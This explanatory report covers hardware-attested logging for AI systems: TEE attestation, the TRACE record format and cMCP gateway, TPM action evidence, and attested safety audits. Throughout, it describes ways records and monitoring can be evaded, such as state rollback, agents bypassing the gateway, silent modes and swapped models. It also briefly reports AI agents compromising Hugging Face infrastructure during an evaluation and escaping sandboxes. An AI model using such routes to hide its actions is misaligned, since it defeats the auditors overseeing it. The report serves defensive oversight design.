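1. The auditor sends a nonce.
2. The logger computes $D = H(\text{public log key} \,\|\, \text{nonce})$. A 512-bit hash exactly fills the report's 64-byte data field.
3. The logger sends $D$ to the secure processor, encrypted with a key that the secure processor placed in the virtual machine at launch. The hypervisor carries the message but can't read it.
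4. The secure processor puts $D$ into an attestation report with the measurement and the firmware versions, and signs the report with the VCEK.
5. The logger returns the report, the public log key, and a signature on the nonce made with the log key.

*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) used a mathematical model of the firmware's interface and found that nothing in the messages exchanged with the secure processor ties them to a particular platform. It describes several ways to exploit this design weakness, including one that compromises the integrity of attestation reports, and proposes small changes to prevent these attacks.

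The auditor checks that the certificates lead to AMD's root key and that AMD has not revoked them. Asad and colleagues recommend keeping a known copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could supply a false one. After checking the VCEK's signature, the auditor turns to the contents:

| Part of the report | What the auditor looks for | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
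| Measurement | The value computed from reviewed source code | The operator loaded different software |
| Policy | Debugging is off | The hypervisor can use debugging commands on the virtual machine |
| Firmware versions | At or above the minimum | An attacker may have extracted an older version's key |
| Data field | $D$, recomputed from the public log key and the nonce | The report is old or belongs to another key |
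| Privilege level | The level at which the logger runs | A less trusted program in the same virtual machine asked for the report |

The auditor then checks the signature on the entry for request 8841 with the public log key. AMD's root key certifies the chain of keys that ends in the VCEK, the VCEK certifies the virtual machine and its log key, and the log key alone signs the entries. This division saves time, because the secure processor is a slow microcontroller that would otherwise have to sign every entry. It also limits the damage if a log key is stolen, because the theft endangers only the logs signed with that key. A thief with AMD's root key could forge credentials for processors that don't exist.

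If every check succeeds, the auditor knows that a virtual machine with the expected measurement, running on a genuine AMD processor, put this public key into a report after the auditor sent the nonce. If the measured code uses only a key it holds itself, the log key existed in that virtual machine at that time.

The report alone can't prove that only the logger has held the private key. A malicious logger could receive the key from the operator over the network and then get the public half attested. It could also generate the key itself and send the operator a copy. Either way, the report and the signatures would still verify. The auditor can rule this out only by reading the measured code, which must generate the key itself, keep it in memory and offer no way to export it.

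The rest of the virtual machine matters as much as the logger. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a program that starts and supervises other programs. In *ENCLAVEX* (2026), Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can open a session with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine. Their design releases secrets only to individually attested programs and disables memory dumps in the virtual machine's kernel. In the chat assistant's case, the administrator works for the operator, so the auditor has to look for remote logins and memory dumps as well as faults in the logger.

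### After the launch

The measurement stays the same while the virtual machine runs. If an intruder exploits a bug in the filter at noon and takes over the logger, a report from one o'clock still contains the measurement taken at launch that morning. The auditor can send a new nonce every hour and learn that the same software was launched on suitable firmware, but not that the software is still intact.

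In *PS-UIE*, Mao and Chang (2026) test a system that narrows this gap. SEV-SNP can divide a virtual machine into four privilege levels, and the system puts a small monitor at the highest level, with Linux below it. Before Linux runs a program file, it sends a request to the monitor. The monitor hashes the file's code, checks for the hash on a signed list, and allows or refuses the request. It also adds a record to a hash chain. An auditor who sends a nonce receives the records and a signed copy of the latest hash, and can use them to detect tampering in transit.

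On a 64-core AMD server, starting a 4-kilobyte program took 1.08 to 1.11 times as long with the monitor as without it. Starting a 1-megabyte program took 8.5 to 9.2 times as long, because the monitor has to hash all the code first. Loading 16 shared libraries took about 2.5 to 2.6 times as long. A shortcut that rejects files plainly missing from the list reduced this to 1.3 times, but it speeds up only refusals. A model server that starts once and runs for weeks would be slowed mostly at startup.

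Mao and Chang assume that Linux faithfully reports to the monitor what is about to run, but an intruder who controls the kernel could run a program without reporting it. The monitor also checks only program files, and much AI software consists of Python scripts, which an approved interpreter reads as data, so the scripts go unchecked. The system refuses to run code that a program generates in memory, because there is no file to check. This is safe, but it would stop software that compiles parts of itself while running. The records list only which programs started, so the filter's verdict on request 8841 would still have to come from the logger.

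### What the hypervisor still controls

Even an intact logger depends on the hypervisor for everything that enters or leaves the virtual machine. If a web server outside the TEE receives the customer's request and passes it on, the operator can change the text before the filter reads it. The log will then accurately describe the altered request instead of the one the customer sent.

The usual remedy is to end the customer's encrypted connection inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine generates the connection's key and puts a hash of the key into the attestation report, so the customer can check that the connection ends there. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) uses this method in a design for whole clusters of servers. The method protects the request from alteration, but the hypervisor can still discard the request before it reaches the logger. The operator can also pose as a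 customer, send a harmless request and obtain a genuine log entry for it.

The clock is a similar problem. In many virtual machines it comes from the hypervisor, which can set it wrong or pause the machine. AMD's newer firmware supports a protected tick counter, which can show that two entries are 40 seconds apart but not what the date is. The date has to come from an outside time server that signs its answers. The hypervisor can delay an answer to make the logger's clock run late, but a logger with a protected tick counter can measure the delay and reject answers that took too long.

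The hypervisor also controls the disk and can switch the virtual machine off at any moment, which erases any entries still in memory. Two older research systems addressed the delay between an event and the protection of its record. SGX-Log, from 2017, moved the core of a Linux logging service into an enclave, Intel's older and smaller type of TEE, which sealed the log before storing it. Its developers observed no slowdown in the programs that sent it messages. HardLog, from 2022, sent entries to a separate device attached to the server. Security-critical events had to wait until their entries were on the device, and entries for other events arrived within 15 milliseconds. Programs ran 6.3% slower on average. Like the software schemes, HardLog can't prevent an operator from sending it false entries if they control the server from the start.

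### Restarting from an old state

SEV-SNP detects old data in memory but not on disk. A logger that has to survive a restart must save its state, including the last hash, the number of entries and perhaps the log key. The secure processor can derive a key that the virtual machine uses to seal this state, as Android KVM documentation describes. The hypervisor can't read or alter the sealed file, but it can keep a copy and restore it later.

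Suppose the operator copies the disk at 14:00. At 14:02 the filter crashes and the assistant answers request 8841 unchecked, which the logger records. The operator switches off the virtual machine, restores the 14:00 copy and restarts the machine. The logger finds a valid state with no trace of the crash. The operator then sends a harmless request, which gets the number 8841 and the result "pass". The same log key has signed two different entries for 8841, and the auditor sees only the second.

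A logger that creates a new log key at every start avoids this trick, because each restart needs a new attestation report. But the operator can still discard the first log, or run two copies of the virtual machine and show the auditor the better one. To guard against duplicates, Schambach and colleagues use a registration service that checks a virtual machine's attestation, issues a signing key and marks the machine as attested, so that a second copy can't take its place. The service runs in its own TEE, and users can attest it directly. An auditor would want to know who can restart that service.

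Another remedy is a monotonic counter, a number that hardware allows to go up but never down. The logger raises the counter with each entry and saves its value with the sealed state. If the counter is at 8,842 after a restart but the saved state records 8,840, the state is old. The counter must keep its value through a power cut, and the hypervisor must not be able to tamper with it. A counter that software simulates inside the virtual machine fails if its value is stored on the same disk as the sealed state, because the hypervisor can roll both back together.

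Counters in permanent memory are also slow to write. A logger can save time by raising the counter only once per batch, but this leaves the entries since the last increase unprotected. An accidental crash between raising the counter and saving the state looks the same as a rollback. The counter can reveal that entries are missing, but not what they contained.

An outside witness, such as the auditor or a time-stamping service, can hold the latest hash and entry count instead. After a restart, the logger retrieves them from the witness and refuses to continue from an older state. The logger must include a nonce in its request, or the hypervisor could replay the witness's response from 14:00. The hypervisor can still remove entries made since the last message to the witness. At the 242 durable records per second that Beshane's prototype achieved, a message every ten seconds leaves up to 2,420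 entries exposed. The hypervisor can also cut the connection, and the logger must then either stop serving customers or continue without a witness.

Repeated attestation can reveal a silent restart if the auditor requires reports on a schedule and expects the same log key each time. As long as the logger never saves its key, the auditor will see either a new key or a missed report after a restart. But the hypervisor can block a report, and AMD's specification includes a setting that leaves the signature blank. The auditor then has to decide whether the gap was a fault or a cover-up.

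### Adding the GPU

The CPU's attestation report covers the virtual machine, but most of the model's computation runs on the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that protects their memory and encrypts their traffic with the CPU. This mode requires a CPU with a TEE, and trust still starts with the CPU.

Schambach and colleagues describe the GPU's side of attestation. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns measurements of its own state, signed with an attestation key that it derives when it starts. A permanent identity key in the device certifies the attestation key, and NVIDIA certifies the identity key. The verifier checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked, then downloads the reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware and compares them with the measurements.

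The logger can join the two reports by listing the public log key, the auditor's nonce and the hash of the GPU's report in one document, and putting that document's hash in the CPU report's data field. The VCEK signature on the CPU report then covers all three. The auditor has to trust NVIDIA as well as AMD, and must check that the measured code sent its work to that GPU.

The GPU's report shows that the device is genuine, is in confidential mode, and has known firmware, but it doesn't identify the model. To identify the model, the auditor still relies on the code in the virtual machine that hashed the weights before sending them to the GPU.

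Attesting an Intel virtual machine and an H200 GPU together took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs. The verifier ran on the same server and had Intel's certificates ready. The researchers also skipped some checks because their processor was a pre-production model and the verifier lacked some of the GPU's expected measurements. A remote auditor would probably wait longer. Attesting at start-up and once an hour adds little delay, but attesting for every chat message would add too much. Signing each entry with the log key avoids that delay.

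### What the protection costs

The performance overhead depends heavily on the software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with and without protection on the same server, which used NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. The last row of the table comes from Schambach and colleagues, who tested an H200, from NVIDIA's previous generation.

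| Setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One B200, 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, same model, well configured | About 3% |
| One B200, 8-billion-parameter model, software as shipped | 34–39% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |
| One H200, 8-billion-parameter model | 35–63% |

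Asad and Grunseid traced most of the avoidable slowdown to how the CPU sends instructions to the GPU. Sending one instruction took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Their test program needed about 181 instructions to produce the next piece of text for a group of eight conversations. When the program sent them one by one, they took 2.64 milliseconds without protection and 6.36 with it, an increase of 141%. When it bundled them into one package, they took 2.50 milliseconds without protection and 2.59 with it, an increase of 4%.

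In the software as shipped, protection also made the CPU and GPU take turns where they normally work at the same time. A patch restored the overlap. With several GPUs, some slowdown remains because the GPUs encrypt the data they send each other, which is why training is still slower with protection on.

The H200 results look much worse, but they come from a small model and batches of 1 to 64 requests, and the loss fell as the batches grew. These results don't establish whether the newer GPU or the better-tuned software accounts for the difference. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential-computing systems, though they report the bad configurations in as much detail as the good ones. Both teams used Intel's TDX, a counterpart to AMD's SEV-SNP, so figures for an AMD server may differ somewhat.

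## Records of what an AI agent did: the TRACE specification and a test of the binding

A payments agent looks up an invoice, finds the supplier in a database and instructs a bank to send money, calling a separate program, known as a tool, for each step. If the bank pays the wrong supplier, an auditor will ask which model was running, which tools the agent called and what rules applied to the calls. The logger on the AMD server could record all this, but if every operator designs its own entry format, the auditor needs a new checking program for each operator.

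TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format for a single signed record of an AI agent's model, hardware, rules and tool calls. According to *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026), five organisations introduced it in June 2026: Microsoft, the chip makers AMD and Intel, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII, a research body in Abu Dhabi) and OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software. In August the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over governance of TRACE.

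The announcement presents TRACE as the joint work of all five, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes OPAQUE as the developer and the others as supporters. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. The magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

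Most of these organisations would profit if auditors began to demand hardware-attested records. AMD and Intel make the processors, Microsoft rents out servers that use them, and OPAQUE sells software that runs on them. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026), OPAQUE's chief platform officer, openly proposes a business model in which anyone may produce the evidence with free tools and companies charge to vouch for it, much as they do with website certificates. Siddique concedes that a paid authority brings back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to prevent, and that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest user.

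### From a tool call to a record

The reference implementation of TRACE is cMCP, a gateway that stands between an agent and its tools. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two, and the "c" stands for "confidential". AgenTrust's *cMCP* (2026), the documentation of the project that maintains the gateway, describes the procedure on a server with a TEE:

1. At start-up the gateway hashes its installed code, its rules and its settings, and puts the result in the data field of an attestation report.
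2. The agent sends a tool call to the gateway instead of to the tool.
3. The gateway checks the call against the rules and allows it, blocks it or blanks out part of it.
4. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a hash chain.
5. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a TRACE record with a key that never leaves the TEE.

In the first step, the gateway computes a hash of its own code, and the processor signs that hash without checking it, so a malicious gateway could report the hash of a legitimate one. The auditor also needs the processor's own measurement, taken at launch, and must confirm that it covers either the gateway or an earlier program that checks the gateway before starting it. The project's first documentation, *cMCP* (2026), claimed that no code ran before the gateway hashed its rules, which can't be literally true because the gateway is code. The later version claims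 only that the hashing happens before the first tool call.

### Reading the sample record

The project's page, *TRACE* (2026), shows a sample record for a payments agent on an AMD server. The record is a single Entity Attestation Token, a format that the IETF standardised in 2025 for claims about a device or program. Its fields come from very different sources and nothing in the record marks the difference, although the page says a reader can verify each field independently.

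| Field | Value in the sample | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime measurement | AMD SEV-SNP, with a hash | Hardware: the processor computes it at launch |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, mode "enforce", version 1.2.0 | Attested code: the gateway hashes the rules it loaded |
| Tool-call transcript | A hash, three calls | Attested code: the gateway records the calls it receives |
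| Key | A public key | Attested code: the gateway holds the private half |
| Model | Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-6, a hash of the weights | Assertion: the model runs outside the gateway |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Assertion: somebody labelled the data |
| Agent's name | Payments processor | Assertion by whoever runs the naming system |
| Issue time | 23 June 2025 | The clock that the software reads |
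| Build provenance | A hash and a security level | Assertion by the service that built the software |
| Appraisal | "Affirming" | The verdict of a named verifier |
| Register entry | An address dated 23 June 2026 | The operator of a public register |

Only the runtime measurement comes straight from the processor. The auditor relies on the gateway's code for the policy, the transcript and the key, so they have to read that code or trust somebody who has. The signature also covers the model name and the data class, but it shows only that the gateway included them.

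The dates in the sample record are a year apart, presumably by mistake, since the record is an illustration. A valid signature would not have prevented the mismatch. In a real dispute, the register's date would be the better evidence, provided the operator doesn't run the register.

The runtime section of the sample also contains a link, named "rim_uri", to AMD's service for attestation key certificates. The name suggests reference values, the measurements that an auditor should expect, but the auditor must get those from somewhere else.

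The transcript field would also be of limited use to an auditor investigating a wrong payment. In the sample it contains only a hash and a count. AgenTrust's later version adds the name of each tool, a data class and the gateway's decision. From these an auditor could learn that the agent called the bank and that the rules allowed it, but would need the underlying call to find out who was paid and how much.

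### A hash of somebody else's model

Anthropic does not publish the weights of claude-sonnet-4-6. The agent in the sample would normally exchange text with a service, so the gateway never receives the weights file and can't hash it. The hash in the record must come from a settings file or from the provider. The record would look the same if the provider had answered with a cheaper model or the operator had made up the hash. The likelihood ratio for the claim that this model answered is therefore about 1, however well the AMD processor protects the gateway.

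The provider could back such a hash with its own evidence by running the model in a TEE, where measured code hashes the weights while loading them, and signing each answer with a key that an attestation report ties to that code. The gateway could then check the signature and store it with the tool call. In a draft submitted to the IETF, Sharif proposes signing each output together with information about the model's origin, and lists silent model substitution by API providers as a threat.

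Even then, an outsider without the weights can't recompute the hash, but could still use it as a label. Two answers with the same hash came from the same file, so any audit results for that file would apply to both. The hash would not cover the instructions that the operator or provider adds to each prompt, or a filter that runs after the model, unless the attested code recorded those too.

An operator that runs a downloadable model on its own server can avoid the problem, because measured code there can read the weights. OPAQUE has proposed a related standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that locks weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

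### Making the gateway the only route

A gateway can make omissions harder to hide, which the hash chains and signatures of the earlier designs could not do. In Zhao's example of the missing email, the agent's log was intact but incomplete, and the mail gateway's list showed that an email was missing. An attested gateway keeps a similar list with code that the operator can't change without detection. The list is complete only if every call has to pass through the gateway.

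If the payments agent keeps the bank password on its own machine, it can write a short script that contacts the bank directly. The gateway's log will then omit that payment, even if its records of all the others are accurate. The usual remedy is to keep the password away from the agent. OneCLI's *Your MCP Gateway Can't See Most of What Your Agent Does* recommends giving the agent only a placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the real password when it forwards a request. If the agent bypasses the gateway, it has no valid password and the request fails. OneCLI sells a product of this kind, but the reasoning holds for any gateway.

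This stops a misbehaving agent but not a dishonest operator, who typed the password into the gateway and can use it elsewhere. To stop the operator too, the gateway could generate its own key inside the TEE. The bank could then check the attestation report and accept only payment orders signed with that key. The bank would also have to confirm that no other key or password works for the account. The operator could still open an account at another bank, so the record can show that every payment from this account passed through the gateway, but not that the agent made no other payments.

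AgenTrust's documentation describes agents that send all their calls to the gateway, but the gateway can't by itself stop an agent from sending calls another way. The project offers a Linux sandbox to confine the agent, which it calls experimental. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OPAQUE, in promoting TRACE, cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OPAQUE argued that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove what a system did. However, an agent that breaks out of its sandbox may also bypass the gateway, and its TRACE record would then omit the actions investigators care about.

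An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the gateway's transcript with the bank statement, but many tool calls leave no record with a third party.

The gateway's settings can also create gaps. cMCP has a "silent" mode, in which it evaluates the rules but doesn't block or log anything, and an "advisory" mode, in which it logs a forbidden call but lets it through. The June documentation described only the hash of the rules as part of the attestation report, and the mode was set in a separate file. The later version also hashes the settings. Without that hash, an auditor can't tell whether a gateway with strict rules was enforcing them.

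By default, cMCP produces one signed record per session. An operator who dislikes how a session is going could switch off the server before the session ends, or discard the record afterwards. Operators can instead configure the gateway to produce a record for each call. A bank could then require a record with every payment order.

Siddique states that a record covers which tools the agent called, how the rules decided each call and which rules the gateway had loaded. Even if every call is recorded, the record does not cover what the tool server does with a call, because the server is outside the TEE. If the agent asks the server to look up one customer and it returns a thousand, or if the server reports a payment that it never made, the record can still be correct in every field.

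A sequence of permitted calls can do harm too. Microsoft gives an example in the documentation of its Agent Governance Toolkit, a separate set of tools for controlling agents. An agent retrieves a confidential personnel document through a search tool and then summarises it in a chat channel. The rules permit both calls, and the toolkit doesn't detect that confidential information has reached people who shouldn't have it.

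### Four test cases

TRACE signs its records with a key that an attestation report certifies. Another method puts a hash of the agent's action in the hardware's signed report itself. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) tests this method with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security component that stores measurements of the software a computer starts and signs them on request. Unlike a TEE, it does not shield running programs from the operating system.

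A TPM keeps its measurements in registers that software can extend but not set freely. The TPM hashes each new measurement together with the register's old value, as in a hash chain. When a verifier asks for a quote, the TPM's equivalent of an attestation report, the TPM signs the register values together with a short piece of data supplied by the requesting software. For that data, Sokolov combined a hash of the outcome in the agent's action record with a nonce from the verifier. One register held a measurement that represented the model.

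| Case | What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Nothing: expected measurements and a new nonce | Attested |
| Swapped model | A different measurement in the model's register | Contested: the signature is valid but the registers don't match |
| Replay | The first quote, presented in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | A different outcome, presented with the first quote | Rejected |

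The forged outcome failed because changing it changed its hash, which no longer matched the data that the TPM had signed. An operator who edited the outcome after a supplier complained would face the same mismatch. But if the operator writes a false outcome before asking for the quote, the quote will still be valid. Like prompt anchoring, the method makes later changes to the operator's record detectable, and it also adds information about the machine.

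That information was artificial in this experiment. A program on an ordinary workstation emulated the TPM chip, so no hardware protected the signing key. For the model measurement, Sokolov entered a labelled number in the register instead of hashing a model file. The action record was also synthetic. The four verdicts show that the messages fit together and that a checking program can distinguish the cases. They provide no evidence that the method would withstand an attacker, and Sokolov does not claim that they do.

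Even with a real TPM, the swapped-model test would depend on the software that supplies the measurement, because the TPM accepts whatever value it receives. An operator could load a cheap model and enter the hash of the expensive one, and the verdict would be "attested". To prevent this, trusted code that starts earlier must itself hash the weights file, and the TPM must also hold a measurement of that code.

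Sokolov separates the verdict on the machine from the verdict on the action, which can be "authorised", "unauthorised" or "indeterminate". A payment might have a manager's valid approval and still come from a machine with the wrong model. The method is chiefly meant to reveal this combination of an "authorised" action and a "contested" machine, because the agent's own log would look clean. A machine with the right model can also carry out a payment that nobody approved. All the test cases used an authorised action, so the experiment didn't test that half of the scheme.

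### A verifier that didn't check the nonce

In the first experiment, Sokolov used a small checking program he wrote as the verifier. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), an IETF draft from August, reports the results of a later version that used Veraison, an open-source verifier. The TPM was again an emulator, but this time the hash of the outcome went into one of its registers.

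Veraison returned "affirming" for the valid quote. It returned "contraindicated" when the register held a different outcome and when Sokolov flipped one byte in the signed data. Veraison's unmodified TPM checks covered the signature and the registers but not the nonce. Sokolov didn't submit a replayed quote in this run, but concludes that one could have passed as "affirming". The "expired" verdict in the first experiment came from Sokolov's own program.

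The sample TRACE record also has "affirming" in its appraisal field. An auditor can't infer from it that anyone checked whether the evidence was fresh. Sokolov suggests that the verifier extract the nonce from the signed data and compare it with the one it sent. If the verifier can't do that, the software around it should make the comparison and reject the result if the nonces differ.

In the draft's example of the intended use, a person authorises an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. The record contains hashes of the authorisation, the payment instruction and the bank's response, and a reference to the evidence about the machine. A reader who has the original documents can check whether each matches its hash, whether the payment was within the limit and whether the agent had already used the authorisation. The draft states that none of this establishes that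 a self-reported outcome actually happened, so the auditor still has to confirm the payment with the bank.

A hash also doesn't hide a value if there are few enough possibilities to try them all. If a record contains the hash of a whole-pound amount between £1 and £10,000, a reader can hash all 10,000 amounts and see which one matches. Sokolov therefore advises designers to mix a secret value into the hash where privacy matters.

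### Why running the model again does not settle it

An auditor who has the weights and the prompt might hope to check an answer by running the model again. Usually this fails, because language models choose their words partly at random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word, and the software draws one. Suppose that an answer is 20 tokens long and that each token had a probability of 0.6. The chance that a second run produces the same answer is

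$$0.6^{20} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 27,000. Real answers are often hundreds of tokens long. A different answer on the second run is therefore no sign of fraud. The auditor could still calculate how probable the recorded answer was under the model, which might expose a gross mismatch, but many other answers would look just as plausible.

To repeat the draw exactly, the auditor would need the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator at the start of the answer. Sokolov points out that the arithmetic must also match. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of addition can change a sum. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each result rounds back to 1,000. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and another machine may combine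 the parts in a different order. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

Signing the outcome avoids some of this trouble, because the signature ties a particular answer to a machine state even if nobody can reproduce the answer. The auditor then has to trust that the measured code passed on the model's real answer, because they can't derive it independently.

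### Recording the conversation itself

A TRACE record contains little of what the customer or the agent wrote. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a format that contains nearly all of it. The format has separate entries for the user's prompt, the model's answer, its written reasoning where available, each tool call, each result and other system events. The entries include times and identifiers, so a reader can match a result to the call that produced it. For agents that write software, the record can also show which lines of which files the agent changed.

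Such a record would be far more useful than a hash and a count for investigating the complaint about request 8841. The auditor could read the customer's question, compare the answer with the customer's copy, and see what the filter returned if the software recorded it as an event. A payments auditor could see the supplier's name and the amount in the tool call.

Birkholz and colleagues want to assure readers that the recorded conversation is the one that took place. The format alone can't do this, because software can also sign a conversation it invented. The draft therefore builds on the IETF's attestation architecture for evidence about the recording software, and on public registers for later checks. Sokolov's draft suggests combining the two kinds of record by including a hash of the full conversation in the short action record. The conversation itself stays in protected storage until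 an auditor needs it.

That separation is useful because full conversations contain personal data and business secrets. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping the conversations for at least 12 months, but acknowledge that privacy law may require operators to keep less.

Another IETF draft, on evidence of agent actions, requires more independence from the operator. Readers must be able to detect omissions and verify the evidence without the operator's cooperation, and an independent custodian must hold the records. A TRACE record that stays on the operator's server fails the last condition even if every signature is valid. All these drafts are proposals by their named authors, and anyone may submit one. The conversation records draft expired in August 2026 under the IETF's six-month limit.

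### What operators use today

The Linux Foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, within ten weeks of its introduction. We can't tell from this how many people use TRACE, because automated test systems may download the same package many times a day, other sites copy the whole collection, and a developer may install a package once out of curiosity. The gateway also runs on an ordinary laptop in a software mode that signs records without hardware evidence, so a working installation may not have produced any hardware-attested records.

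AgenTrust calls cMCP a "Developer Preview" and warns that later versions may break compatibility. By July, according to Siddique, its verifiers had successfully checked a genuine AMD report from a Microsoft cloud server and a genuine Intel quote from a Google one. The developers had not yet tested the TPM version in the same way. They were still working on entering each record in a public register, and had not yet extended attestation to the tool servers or GPUs.

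The June documents are also inconsistent about which platforms worked. TRACE's page listed NVIDIA's H100 and OPAQUE's runtime as supported. The cMCP documentation from the same month listed GPU support as planned for the next version and described the OPAQUE connection as a stub, a placeholder with no working code. The format could describe these platforms before the gateway could produce evidence from them.

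AgenTrust's later version uses the first supported hardware it finds, checking for one of Microsoft's confidential virtual machines, then a TPM, and then AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. A server with both a TPM and SEV-SNP could therefore produce records based on the TPM, which AgenTrust rates as "medium" assurance, compared with "high" for SEV-SNP. To offer the stronger protection, an operator has to select SEV-SNP in the settings, and an auditor has to check the platform field to confirm that it was used.

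AgenTrust invites companies that use cMCP in production to add their names to a public list. The Linux Foundation's announcement quotes executives from AMD, Intel, OPAQUE and TII, all of which helped create TRACE, but it does not name any operator that uses TRACE records or any auditor who has relied on one.

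## Audits: safety tests and guardrails run inside protected hardware

An auditor can learn from tool-call records what an agent did, but little about how its model responds to dangerous requests. Developers usually offer test scores as evidence of that. They may also promise that a guardrail, a program that screens requests and answers like the filter on request 8841, runs alongside the model. Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for both. Two research teams have built prototypes that replace the developer's word with a hardware-signed record.

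### Hidden weights and hidden questions

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, loses much of its value once the questions get into a model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. An auditor therefore wants to keep its questions from the developer, while the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. If the auditor tests the model through the developer's ordinary service, the developer receives every question in readable form. The developer can promise not to store the questions, but the auditor can't check that it kept the promise.

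*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the developer's and the auditor's secrets in one TEE that neither side can look into. The design has three runs, each in a fresh TEE. The TEE begins each run by publishing an attestation report containing a new public key. The developer and the auditor check this report, then use the key to encrypt whatever they send.

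1. Preparation, which is optional. The developer sends in the model. The TEE makes a smaller copy by storing each weight with fewer bits, which engineers call quantising. It then publishes a report with the hashes of both versions.
2. The audit. The developer sends the model, and the auditor sends the questions and the code that asks and scores them. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the software that does the measuring. It publishes a single overall score with a report.
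3. Service. A new TEE downloads the earlier reports from a public register and includes them in its own report. The developer loads the model, and the TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash is not the expected one. Customers then send encrypted prompts, and each answer comes with a report.

The last two runs produce the reports that matter to a customer:

$$\text{audit report} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(m,\ H(M),\ H(C \,\|\, Q),\ R\big)$$

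$$\text{answer report} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(m',\ H(M),\ p,\ x,\ R\big)$$

Here $m$ and $m'$ are the measurements of the two TEEs, $M$ is the model, $C$ the audit code, $Q$ the questions, $R$ the score, $p$ the customer's prompt and $x$ the answer. After the usual checks on both reports, the customer compares their model hashes. If they match, the model that answered is the one that was scored. An operator who substitutes a cheaper model can't produce a matching report.

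An implementer would have to make sure the signature covers the score, $R$. Schnabl and colleagues describe the audit report as binding the score to the model and the test, but their pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the signing function and publishes the score separately. If the software followed the pseudocode exactly, someone who controlled the connection to the register could change the score without invalidating the signature.

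The smaller copy creates another gap, because the design allows the developer to have it tested and then serve the full model. The preparation report links the two by proving that the small model came from the full one, but it doesn't prove that they behave alike. A customer who relies on the score has to assume that they do.

A developer could also have many versions tested and advertise only the best. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who found that one leading laboratory had tried 27 private variants on a public ranking site before publishing the top scorer. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor must send its questions to a fresh TEE for every run, so the auditor at least knows how many runs there were. A customer can check the register for audits that began but never produced a score, unless someone blocked the opening report.

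### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE whose users must trust Amazon instead of the chip maker, and could not use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a downloadable Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, including attempts to provoke harmful answers).

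| | TEE, four processor cores | No TEE, four cores | No TEE, GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries, XSum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers, ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the TEE and 8 minutes on the GPU. The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no TEE. The TEE's protection slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger server. Most of the remaining cost difference came from running the model without a GPU.

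A few dollars hardly matter for a test of 500 prompts, but in the third run the operator would pay the extra cost on every answer to every customer.

GPUs with their own protected mode have since removed most of this slowdown. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran the same Llama model, without cutting it down, on an Intel server with an NVIDIA H100. Testing it on all 57 MMLU subjects took 7.93 minutes with the attested record and 7.73 without it. Both runs took place inside a TEE, so the difference is the time added by making the record and excludes any slowdown from the TEE itself.

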